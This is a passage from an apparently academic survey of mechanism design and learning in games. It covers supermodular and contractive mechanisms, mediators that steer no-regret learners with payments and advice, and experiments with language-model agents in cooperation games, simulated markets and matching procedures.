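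The evidence that a β just below the threshold is good enough is weaker than the evidence against β = 0. Each version had only four or five sessions, and results varied widely between them. At α = β = 20, the share of player 2s choosing 16 ranged from 2% in one session to 48% in another. Player 1s played the exact equilibrium nearly twice as often at β = 20 as at β = 18, with a p-value of 0.064, so the test could have missed a real difference. Player 2s also approached equilibrium more slowly at 18, although they caught up. For each unit that player 1's price rises, player 2's best price falls by 0.5 at β = 0, by 0.03 at β = 18 and not at all at β = 20, so the formula gives little reason to expect a jump between 18 and 20. No session tested a value between 0 and 18, so the results do not show how far below the threshold a designer can set β and still be close enough.

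Students do not seem to have converged just because a larger penalty for mismatched prices made matching the obvious choice. Nearly half of all first-round prices were 20, but in the four versions with β of 18 or more, students moved towards 16 instead of settling on 20. Player 2s matched less often at β = 0, but the difference was no longer significant once Chen and Gazzale accounted for the profit that matching would have cost those players. Doubling α, which makes player 1's mistakes more expensive without affecting supermodularity, had inconsistent effects.

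More rounds would probably not have eliminated the difference between β = 0 and the higher values of β. Chen and Gazzale fitted three learning models to the data and used the one that predicted best to simulate 500 rounds. With α at 20, the share of player 2s within one unit of equilibrium reached 57% at β = 0 and between 83% and 93% at the higher values.

### Making other mechanisms supermodular

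Few mechanisms have a parameter as convenient as β. *Supermodular mechanism design* (Mathevet, 2010) shows how to convert mechanisms that are not supermodular into ones that are. In its setting, people report private information, and money enters everyone's payoff additively. The original mechanism may give people reason to lower their reports when others raise theirs, as long as this effect is bounded.

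One way to overcome it is to add the following payment to each person's payoff:

k × own report × (sum of the others' reports − its expected value).

If the others report truthfully and people's information is independent, the bracketed term averages zero. Nobody expects to gain or lose from the extra payment, so truthful reporting remains an equilibrium. But the payment makes raising one's report more profitable when others report high numbers, and a large enough k makes the game supermodular.

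If k is too large, people respond more strongly to one another, which can create new equilibria. Learning might then lead to an equilibrium the designer did not want. Mathevet's earlier paper, *Supermodular Bayesian Implementation*, therefore looks for mechanisms with the smallest possible gap between the lowest and highest equilibrium.

### Contractive mechanisms

In *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, Healy and Mathevet (2012) argue that supermodularity is the wrong target for many mechanisms. Suppose two players choose numbers between −100 and 100, and each does best by choosing twice the other's number, or the nearest number allowed. The game is supermodular, but it has equilibria at −100, 0 and 100, so Milgrom and Roberts's theorem rules out nothing. Players who start slightly away from 0 move to a corner. If each instead did best by choosing half the other's number,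 both would converge to 0.

What matters here is how strongly people respond, not in which direction. A mechanism is contractive if, for any two sets of messages m and m′,

distance between best responses to m and m′ ≤ ξ × distance between m and m′,

for some fixed ξ below 1. Such a game has exactly one equilibrium. Healy and Mathevet prove that play converges to it under a broad family of rules in which people best-respond to recent play.

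In five-person experiments with the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, including Chen and Tang's, the game became contractive when the penalty parameter γ was 30 and supermodular only when it was 80. Healy and Mathevet report that groups did not converge at γ = 1, converged very slowly at 10 and converged quickly from 30 upwards. This evidence suggests that a designer could use a much smaller penalty than supermodularity requires.

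By contrast, students in Chen and Gazzale's experiment rarely chose 16 when β = 0, even though the formulas for the players' best responses are contractive under a suitable measure of distance. If both players best-respond to the other's last price, the distance from 16 halves every two rounds. Contraction predicts where best responses lead, but people who make mistakes or rely on a long record of past prices may need a stronger pull toward 16.

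### Why one message is not enough

Healy and Mathevet wanted their public-goods mechanisms to reach a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each person pays a personal price per unit equal to what one more unit is worth to them. Nobody is then worse off than without the public good. They prove that if each person sends only one number, no smooth mechanism of the usual kind can always reach this outcome and also be contractive. When the range of possible preferences is wide enough, every combination of messages is an equilibrium for some of them. The mechanism must therefore charge Lindahl prices at every combination, so it cannot add the penalties that would stabilise learning.

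In Healy and Mathevet's mechanism, each person requests an amount and also guesses a neighbour's request. The group buys the average request, and wrong guesses bring penalties that vanish in equilibrium. If one person requests more, the average rises, which gives the others reason to request less, but the rules also lower the others' prices, which gives them reason to request more. With the right settings, these effects nearly cancel, so nobody overreacts to the change.

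To find those settings, the designer must know limits on how quickly each person's value for an extra unit falls as the amount grows. A wider range of possible preferences requires larger penalties. The proof also assumes that money enters payoffs additively. Earlier results by James Jordan and Taesung Kim imply that no well-behaved mechanism of this kind is stable for completely general preferences.

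### What participants pay before play settles

Large penalties are harmless in equilibrium, where nobody pays them, but people can spend a long time out of equilibrium. In *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) had University of Arizona students play 40 rounds of one of three mechanisms in groups of three. Nine groups played each mechanism. In Walker's mechanism, each person sends one number. In Kim's and Chen's, each person also predicts the total amount of the public good. Only Chen's was supermodular. The table covers the last 20 rounds, and the budget gap is the average absolute difference between the taxes a group paid and the cost of the public good.

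| Mechanism | Share of possible gain from the public good | Participants worse off than without it | Average gain | Average budget gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 26% | about 29% | 63 | 0 |
| Kim | 77% | about 5% | 187 | 48 |
| Chen | 78% | about 40% | 190 | 971 |

Requests in Chen's mechanism came closest to equilibrium, but its budget gaps were about five times the gain from the public good. Someone has to cover a shortfall, while participants pay for a surplus. Kim's mechanism produced almost the same gain with budget gaps a fraction of the size. Van Essen and colleagues also tried Chen's mechanism with the smallest penalties that kept it supermodular. Groups then stayed further from equilibrium, and the budget gap still exceeded the largest possible gain in 68% of cases. Chen and Gazzale found a milder version of the same problem, with larger budget surpluses at β = 40 than at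 18 or 20.

Healy and Mathevet describe a version of their mechanism that balances the budget in every round for groups of at least five, but they did not test it on people. Its extra terms make it more complicated, and a convergence theorem does not guarantee that people will learn a complicated mechanism. For example, Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima designed a mechanism in 1992 that must reach the intended outcome if players keep ruling out bad strategies. When Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested it in 1996, their subjects had moved no closer to equilibrium after 14 rounds.

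## A mediator that pays learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

Using a mechanism like Groves and Ledyard's requires the authority to write the rules of the game, which outsiders rarely have. A mediator can leave the rules as they are. It chooses one of the game's existing equilibria and offers payments that draw learning agents towards it. Because the target is already an equilibrium, the average payment can shrink towards zero, whereas a road toll has to continue permanently. This kind of mediator observes the players, pays them and sometimes advises them, but it never acts for them.

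### Promises that nobody collects

The idea began with Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*. They considered an interested party who cannot change the rules, forbid actions or charge anyone, but can promise payments that depend on what the players do. They assumed only that the players believe the promises and avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action always does at least as well and sometimes does better. The k in the title is the amount the party actually has to pay when everyone behaves as it wants.

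For some outcomes k is zero. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting hare always brings 3, while hunting stag brings 4 if the other hunter joins in and 1 otherwise. Suppose a mediator promises 2 to anyone who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. A lone stag hunter now gets 3, the same as for hunting hare, so hunting stag is never worse than hunting hare and is better if the other hunter also hunts stag. When both hunt stag, the mediator pays nothing. Similar promises can implement any pure Nash equilibrium with k = 0, which is possible only for Nash equilibria.

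### A small bonus for learners

A promise of exactly 2 may not move learners who already hunt hare. Each gets 3 and would also get 3 by switching alone, so neither has any regret and both can carry on. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, fix this by adding a small bonus, α, for playing the target action. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the payment to player i is

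- 0 if i does not play its target action
- α if everyone plays their target actions
- 1 + α if i plays its target action and somebody else does not.

If players randomise and s_i is the probability that i plays its target action, the expected payment is

s_i × (1 + α − the product of the other players' s_j).

For i, the target action is now better than any other by at least α, whatever the others do. If the others all play their target actions, i's target action is a best response even without the bonus, which adds another α. If any of them deviates, i's target action gives at least 1 + α, while any other action gives at most 1.

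The proof that both departures and payments vanish takes only a few steps. Let R(T) be an upper limit on each player's total regret over T rounds, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The payments stretch the range of payoffs, but to less than 4, so a player's average regret is at most 4R(T)/T in the original units. A player who departs in a share δ of rounds loses at least αδ on average compared with always playing the target action. So δ can be at most 4R(T)/(αT). With n players, the share of rounds in which anyone departs is at most ε/α, where

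ε = 4nR(T)/T.

Each player's average payment per round is at most α for the bonus plus ε/α for compensation, since compensation is due only when another player departs. With α = √ε, departures occur in at most a fraction √ε of rounds, and each player receives at most 2√ε per round on average. The paper's measure of distance from the target is also at most 2√ε, because it counts each departure twice, once for the missing target outcome and once for the outcome that replaced it.

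For two players with R(T) = √T, this limit is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after a hundred million. Over the million rounds, at least one player may depart from the target in up to 9% of rounds, and each may receive up to 18% of the largest possible payoff per round. Reaching a limit of 0.01 would take about 100 billion rounds. Total spending still grows, roughly as T^(3/4), because the number of rounds rises faster than the average payment falls.

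These are worst-case limits, and common learning rules can do much better. Under exponential weights with learning rate η, the odds of a player choosing any other action over the target shrink by a factor of at least e^(ηα) every round. With η = 0.1 and the α for a million rounds, these odds fall tenfold about every 260 rounds. Unlike in the routing games, large steps are harmless here because a player's best action no longer depends on what the others do, so there is nothing to overshoot.

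The result is also stronger than the usual guarantee that average play converges. In matching pennies, average play can match the equilibrium while the players cycle far from it. This can't happen when the target is a pure equilibrium, because average play can approach a single outcome only if nearly every round produces it. Players may still depart from the target occasionally, so this is not quite last-iterate convergence, but an operator could rely on getting the target outcome in most rounds.

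### Why a fixed budget is not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget B works against every group of no-regret players. In their example, two players want to coordinate on action A or action B, and the mediator prefers B. The players stay at A whenever the mediator's offer leaves it an equilibrium. When it doesn't, they play a combination of actions for which the mediator must pay them more than ½ in total. They can do this at most 2B times before the budget runs out, and each time adds only a limited amount of regret. With a budget of 100, they play the mediator's preferred equilibrium in at most 10,200 rounds, however long the game lasts.

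Real learners may not need the bonus forever. Mutual stag hunting is a strict equilibrium, so ordinary learners that get close enough to it stay there without being paid. A mediator who knew that its agents used such a rule could then stop paying. The growing budget provides a guarantee that covers every possible no-regret learner, including ones that seem designed to extract payments.

### Sequential games and hidden choices

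In poker and many negotiations, players move in sequence and do not see everything. A strategy must then include a plan for situations that may never come up. If the mediator can see each player's full plan, it can use a payment with three parts:

- a small bonus for following the target plan
- the difference between what the player would have earned had everyone else followed their target plans and what it actually earned
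- an amount the player cannot influence, which keeps the payment from being negative.

The middle part removes the effect of other players' mistakes, so each player learns as if the others were already at the target. No payment exceeds 3, and the average payment shrinks at the same rate as in one-shot games.

Usually, though, a mediator sees only the moves that players actually make. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no fixed cap on payments per round works in every game. Their counterexample is a stag hunt for n players. Most of the time, chance picks one player to hunt alone, and that player gets ½ for choosing hare and nothing for choosing stag. With probability 1/(n + 1), all the players hunt together instead, choosing in turn from a random starting point. Everyone gets 1 if all choose stag, but as soon as one player chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing.

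Suppose everyone chooses hare and the mediator wants to tempt one player to switch. It could pay for choosing stag in solo hunts, but it would have to keep paying even after everyone had switched. The only other useful time to pay is in a group hunt where this player goes first and chooses stag, and the next player chooses hare. This happens 1/n as often as the player's solo hunts, so the payment has to exceed n/2 to outweigh the hare they give up. For any cap on payments, a large enough group pushes the required payment above the cap. The proof uses 32 players for a cap of 8.

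Steering becomes possible again if the payment cap can grow with the length of the game, T. The mediator pays each player a small bonus if everyone has followed the target. If anyone has not, it makes a large payment P to each player who did. When regret grows as √T, P grows as T^(1/8). The table shows how quickly the guaranteed limits shrink at that level of regret, leaving out factors that depend on the game.

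| What the mediator sees | Target chosen in advance | Target computed while steering |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a one-shot game, or full plans in a sequential game | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/6) |
| Only actual moves in a sequential game | T^(−1/8) | open problem |

Halving the limit takes 16 times as many rounds at T^(−1/4), 64 times at T^(−1/6) and 256 times at T^(−1/8). The constant factors omitted from these rates can be enormous. For a sequential game with only ten possible endings, the theorem for actual moves starts to apply after about 655 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues did not try to tighten these constants.

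### How advice turns a correlated equilibrium into a target

Payments alone cannot always steer players to a mixed equilibrium. Suppose two players each gain 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they differ, while a bystander loses 10 whenever they match. The best equilibrium for the three together has both players choosing at random. But without payments, the players can settle on matching actions, which is also an equilibrium. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the mediator must pay each player at least 2 every round. Zhang and colleagues prove that payments whose average per round shrinks to zero cannot solve this problem.

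A mediator can steer players to a correlated equilibrium by combining payments with advice. It privately recommends actions drawn from the equilibrium and rewards players who obey. Obeying the mediator is then a single strategy in a larger game. No player gains by disobeying while the others obey, so universal obedience is a pure Nash equilibrium of that game, and the mediator can steer players to it like any other pure equilibrium.

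In Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, a tie gives each player −6. Suppose the mediator tells one player to play paper and the other to play rock, but the second player disobeys and also plays paper. The obedient player gets −6 instead of the 1 it would have received if both had obeyed. The mediator pays it the missing 7, plus 5 more so that no possible payment is negative. If the obedient player had chosen rock or scissors, the mediator would have paid it 0 or 3, respectively. With these payments, the differences in payoff between its actions are the same as if the other player had obeyed.

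The same method works in matching pennies. The mediator tosses a coin for each player and pays a small bonus for showing the side it lands on. The players' actual play then approaches the equilibrium instead of spiralling away from it. But once one player follows the coin, the other is indifferent between heads and tails, so only the bonus gives them a reason to follow theirs. Unlike in the stag hunt, the mediator could not count on the players to stay at the equilibrium if it stopped paying.

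When the mediator gives advice, a learner must have no regret compared with any rule for turning advice into actions, not just any single action. A learner that never reads the advice fails this test even if it has no regret in the original game.

The mediator may also base its advice on information the players lack, such as everyone's cards. The equilibria it can then reach are called Bayes-correlated equilibria, and they include every mixed Nash equilibrium. If the mediator does not know which equilibrium is best, it can run its own no-regret learner to find it while steering the players, at the slower rate in the table. This avoids a large calculation beforehand, but the mediator still needs to know the players' payoffs.

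### Experiments in four small games

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule for observed moves on three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny version of Battleship, a game between two competing drivers, and a game between a smuggler and a sheriff. In the last game, the smuggler may load an illegal item worth 5 and offer the sheriff a bribe of up to 2 not to inspect it. Every player learned with CFR+, a fast no-regret method developed for poker. The mediator computed the best equilibrium in advance, paid nothing for the first ten rounds, and then started steering the players toward that equilibrium.

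The tests scaled P by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and covered several kinds of equilibrium for each game. In every game, the learners moved to the mediator's preferred result. Larger payments made them converge faster but cost more. In most cases, a multiplier of 8 or less brought them to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, far sooner than the theorem guarantees.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments kept P fixed, which fails in some games, and adjusted the bonus according to how far play still was from the target. This worked in four small games with one learning rule. The results do not show how well the method would work with agents that learn in different ways, or in a game too large for the mediator to solve in advance.

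### Targets that are not equilibria

The mediator's payments can vanish only if its target is an equilibrium, and a mediator that chooses another target can end up paying a lot. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Suppose the mediator targets mutual cooperation with a bonus of 0.1. If the other player cooperates, defecting still earns more than cooperating (1 rather than 0.7). If the other player defects, cooperating earns more, because the mediator pays the lone cooperator 1.1 in compensation. So one player settles on defecting and the other on cooperating, and the mediator pays 1.1 every round. To keep both cooperating, it would have to pay each of them more than 0.4 a round for as long as they play.

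*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) examines whether information can replace some of the mediator's payments. Two players repeatedly decide whether to invest, without knowing if conditions are good or bad. A player who does not invest gets 0, and one who invests alone gets z. If both invest, each gets z + y, where y is positive in good conditions and negative in bad ones. The mediator wants both players to invest every time. It knows the conditions and sends a public signal about them.

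The paper proves that in some of these games neither signals alone nor signals with vanishing payments can achieve this. For example, suppose that when players invest together, each gains 0.3 in good conditions, which occur 70% of the time, and loses 1.3 in bad ones, for an average of −0.18 a round. A player can always get 0 by never investing, so a no-regret player will keep investing only if the mediator pays at least 0.18 a round on average. Signals can't replace this payment because they can only change when players invest, which doesn't make investing every round profitable.

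Yorulmaz and colleagues set the payment M high enough for investing to be worthwhile even in bad conditions:

M + z + y_bad > 0.

In the example, that means a payment above 1.3. Such a payment makes investing the dominant choice in both conditions, but it can be more than necessary. If the signal reveals nothing, players respond to the average, and any payment above 0.18 is enough.

The paper also adds a signalling phase before the repeated game. The players find out how the mediator will choose its signals, work out their best joint response and start learning from there. This speeds up convergence by a constant factor. With two actions and a regret bound that holds with 95% probability, the bound is about 40% lower for a player who starts with a 99% chance of choosing the right action than for one who starts at 50%. But the phase assumes that players can coordinate on a joint optimum, which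 is a much stronger assumption than no regret.

In 50 simulated runs of each of two games, players who went through the signalling phase reached the target faster than players who started at random. The mediator paid 0.24 in one game and 0.60 in the other. But investing was worthwhile without payments in both games, in one because it was profitable in both conditions, and in the other because the signal revealed nothing and investing together brought 0.10 on average. The simulations therefore support the claim about speed but do not test the minimum payment.

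### What the mediator must know, and who must believe it

For a pure target in a one-shot game, the payment formula uses only the target actions and the range of the payoffs. The mediator must still be sure that the target is an equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. With advice, or in sequential games with observed plans, the mediator needs the payoffs themselves to work out what players would have earned if the others had obeyed.

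A mediator that does not know the agents' payoffs could try to learn them by watching how the agents respond to payments. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) proves that a mediator that can use both payments and signals can learn the payoff functions of any no-regret agents without knowing their learning rules. The agents do not need to forget old payoffs or respond immediately to each new offer. Without payments, learning the payoffs is impossible in general unless the mediator knows the agents' learning rules or the game meets extra conditions. The mediator therefore generally has to pay to learn the payoffs before it can rely on its choice of target.

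An error in the regret limit does less damage. The mediator uses this limit, R(T), and the planned number of rounds to set the bonus. If two players' regret over a million rounds is four times what the mediator assumed, the limit on departures rises from 9% to 36% of rounds, and the limit on payments rises from 0.18 to 0.45. If regret still vanishes over time, departures eventually do too. A mediator that doesn't know the limit could keep the bonus constant, but would then have to pay it forever.

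Monderer and Tennenholtz need a reliable mediator because their players reason about its promises in advance. A promise has no effect on a program that learns only from the payoffs it receives. The program must try the target action while others depart from it and collect the compensation, perhaps many times. The mediator therefore has to pay learners, whereas the promise alone is enough for players who reason. If it stops paying too early, the learners face the original game again and may return to the worse equilibrium.

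Owners who program their agents together could also exploit the compensation. Suppose the target gives two players 0.5 each, while a departure by one of them gives the pair 0.6 in total. By taking turns to depart, they collect a total of about 1.6 a round, mostly from the mediator, instead of about 1. Each player would have earned more by always playing the target action, so each has regret and the theorem does not cover them. An operator would want to check that the agents have low regret before relying on the theorem.

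### Steering through play alone

A participant who cannot pay anyone may still steer a learner through its own choice of actions. In *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, Zhang, Du and Dong (2026) ask when one player, the controller, can bring a learner to any mixed strategy that gives every action positive probability. The learner uses a continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader rule, a family that includes exponential weights. The learner keeps a running score for each action, and only the differences between scores affect its choices.

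With one learner, two conditions are together necessary and sufficient. The controller must have a mixed strategy that uses all its own actions and leaves the learner indifferent among its actions. The controller must also be able to shift the learner's score differences in every direction by changing its mixture. While the controller plays the indifference strategy, the score differences stay fixed. Small changes to the mixture shift them, and returning to the indifference strategy holds the learner in place.

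Ordinary rock-paper-scissors meets both conditions. But suppose the learner gets 3 instead of 0 when both players choose scissors. The controller can now make the learner indifferent only by playing rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third, with no paper. Whatever the controller plays, the learner's score for rock can never rise relative to the average of its scores for paper and scissors. Any fall is therefore permanent, which puts many strategies out of the controller's reach.

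For several learners, Zhang, Du and Dong give only sufficient conditions. In one example, the controller's choice sets the payoffs of a game between two learners. If the controller mixes its three actions equally, the learners play matching pennies and cycle in closed loops. The controller can move them from one loop to another and reach any target by departing from the equal mixture at the right moments. But the equal mixture does not hold them there, so play can reach a target without settling at it.

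All this assumes that the controller knows the payoffs and the learning rule, and it ignores how much steering lowers the controller's own payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers the more realistic case where two players each know only their own payoffs. The controller aims, for its own benefit, at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. The same techniques can therefore be used to exploit a no-regret learner.

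### Intervening on one member of a team

In a large team, sending advice or payments to every agent may be impractical. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) guides one agent and lets the others adapt to it. All the agents share a reward for the main task. The chosen agent also gets a reward for a second goal that does not conflict with the task, and an added neural network module turns that goal into an input to the agent's learning.

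The reasoning uses a graph that shows which decisions depend on which others. If two agents each need to know the other's strategy to choose their own, the graph contains a loop, and agents that learn separately may never settle on compatible strategies. Guiding one agent can break the loop, because its behaviour gives the others something definite to respond to.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a navigation task and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. Hanabi has many equilibria because a team can agree on many different meanings for a hint. The second goal was to follow a convention that human players use. Over five runs with different random seeds, guiding one agent worked about as well on the main task as guiding all of them, and better on the second goal. With one guided agent, agents that learned separately performed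 about as well as centrally trained ones. When that agent got the extra reward without the added module, the team still achieved the second goal but did worse on the main task.

These results are less certain than the payment theorems. The paper proves that some intervention on one agent makes the desired result at least as likely as before, but not that learning will find that intervention or that the team will converge. A high score for following the convention is only indirect evidence of a Nash equilibrium. The designer must know in advance how the agents' decisions depend on one another, and in the tests, the guided agent was always the same preselected one. Guiding that agent would have little effect on a team whose other members barely respond to it.

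## Mediators and market rules among language-model agents

A mediator that pays or advises players leaves each of them to choose its own action. Another kind acts for the players who delegate to it, and can change the outcome without paying anyone. Researchers have recently tested such mediators, along with other rules for games and markets, on agents that run on large language models. Unlike simpler learners, these agents can read the rules and reason about them before their first move.

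### Delegating in the prisoner's dilemma

In 2009, Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed games in which players can let a mediator act for them. The mediator announces in advance how it will act for each group of players that might delegate, but it cannot force anyone to delegate. An outcome is a mediated equilibrium if some mediator produces it when everyone delegates and no player would gain by refusing while the others delegate.

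In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|
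| Player 1 delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 delegates, player 1 gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating directly, so both players delegating is an equilibrium. This holds only because the mediator defects for a lone delegator. If it cooperated instead, player 1 could refuse to delegate, defect and get 3.

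Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Against a defector, delegating and defecting both yield 1, so neither player gains by delegating first. But delegating never yields less than defecting, and it yields more on average if the other player might delegate. So if both players start with some chance of delegating, the odds of delegating rather than defecting rise every round under exponential weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, two players who start by delegating 10% of the time and otherwise defect reach 50% after about 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 rounds if they start at 1%.

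Even a small fee for using the mediator can stop players from learning to delegate. If the other player delegates with probability q and the fee is f, delegating yields a payoff of 1 + q − f and defecting yields 1. With a fee of 0.1, players who delegate less than 10% of the time drift back to defecting.

### Six models and four mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared delegation with other ways of supporting cooperation. It tested six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma above, a trust game, a three-player public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which a player earns a bonus by undercutting the other's price.

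Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw a record of each new partner's recent play. A fuller version also showed how that partner's former partners had behaved. Contracts let players agree on payments to one another that depended on their actions. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, and the group voted on which to use.

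Tewolde and colleagues ran nearly every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection among models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
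| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The first column of scores measures cooperation, not convergence. The second column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The simulation works much like exponential weights, with whole models in place of actions. The mix of models converges, but each model keeps behaving as it did in the original games. The simulation eliminates GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, when there is no mechanism, and the models that delegate too rarely when there is mediation.

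GPT-4o averaged 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the best choice but still randomised to stay unpredictable. Some of the proposed mediators were also flawed. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and under a smaller share in the other two games.

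In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an account of the same experiments for the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that the models found some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states the new incentives explicitly, whereas the models have to interpret a record of past play. The fuller record made scores worse, which fits this explanation. Tewolde also warns that the experiments compared only one or two versions of each mechanism, so other versions could produce a different ranking.

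### A marketplace with disruptive traders

Contracts did much worse in a more complicated setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit of the other two that it consumed. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours and could exchange messages. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without giving anything in return.

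Each market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four disruptive agents after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 traders. These agents followed a fixed program that always cheated. The table shows the original agents' average utility, summed over the rounds.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
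| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

If both parties to a trade delegated it, the mediator carried it out and neither could cheat. Delegation was free and took one step, and agents used it for 58% of trades. A contract required a proposal, a signature and then delivery. Agents completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 8,330 under mediation. The number of trades does not fully explain the differences in utility, since the messages-only market had 12,563 trades but produced less utility than mediation.

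Ng and Shen then replaced the fixed cheats with language-model agents and tried six versions of their instructions. The most damaging version had them make many attractive-looking offers, cheat anyone who accepted, and spread suspicions that other traders could not check. For example, an agent would cite a real trade and then claim that the partner was saving its best prices for someone else. This version reduced the original agents' utility under mediation by 13%, to 1,350.

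These results are only suggestive because Ng and Shen ran each condition once. The first version of the hostile instructions raised utility by 14%, about as much as the worst one lowered it, so chance could explain much of the 15% gap between mediation and the second-best condition. Ng and Shen call mediation robust because utility stayed positive under attack. But utility also stayed positive in every other condition with the fixed cheats, and they tested the language-model attackers only against mediation.

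"Market stability" here means that honest agents keep gaining from trade. Ng and Shen did not test whether prices or strategies settled. Average utility could stay level while individual traders kept changing partners and terms.

### Matching without negotiation

In matching theory, a matching of job seekers to companies is stable if no job seeker and company both prefer each other to their assigned partners. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests whether language-model agents reach stable matchings through negotiation or need a central procedure.

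One such procedure is deferred acceptance. Each job seeker submits a ranking of companies, and the procedure sends an application to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. With five job seekers and five companies, the process must end within 25 applications, because nobody applies to the same company twice. The result is stable if the rankings are true, and no job seeker can gain by submitting a false one.

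Hoshino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five agents on each side. They varied the preferences and described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nursery places, running 100 trials of each combination. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds, the share never exceeded 60%. Agents who chose their own negotiating partners did better, reaching a stable matching in 99% or 100% of trials in a few settings.

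In two settings taken from an earlier experiment on people, 95% of the agents' rankings under deferred acceptance were truthful, compared with about 55% of people's. As with deferred acceptance, a false report doesn't help under the top trading cycles procedure, but Gemini was truthful there only about 70% to 90% of the time. Agents were less truthful when the market was for jobs than when it was for schools, even though the rules were identical. An operator therefore can't assume that agents will follow the best strategy just because one exists.

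Each agent submitted its ranking once, so the experiment did not involve learning. The repeated adjustment took place inside the procedure, which always stops. A designer who can centralise a market this way needs the agents to report honestly but does not need them to converge.

### The argument that reasoning agents need no special design

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that reasoning agents can reach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games without extra training. In Kang's model, an agent has a list of strategies the other player might follow, such as always defecting or cooperating until the agent defects. After each round, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each strategy. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and chooses the plan that would do best against it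 over all future rounds. Kang includes the random draw because language models generate answers by sampling and do not reliably choose the best option.

Strategies that predict the wrong moves lose probability as evidence builds up. Eventually the agent almost always draws either the other player's true strategy or one that calls for the same response. If this happens for every agent, the agents' play eventually gets as close as desired to an equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

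It also requires several assumptions:

- Each agent's list must contain the strategy that the other player is actually using. This is demanding, because the other player is learning too, so its true strategy is an entire learning procedure.
- Experience must rule out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response.
- Agents must see all past actions and carry out the plans they choose. They must also know their own payoffs, although Kang extends the result to agents who learn them from noisy private observations.
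- The game must not belong to a class that includes rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

The theorem is therefore consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's result that uncoupled rules fail in some games. Kang's agents remember the past, and their beliefs already include the right answer as a possibility, which provides much of the coordination that uncoupled learners lack.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about sales promotions, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds each. One version of the agent chose actions directly, one predicted the other's next move before responding, and one used the full procedure of inferring a strategy and planning ahead. By rounds 190 to 200, all three versions played actions consistent with some equilibrium in every run, except that the direct version never did so in a game about product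 quality.

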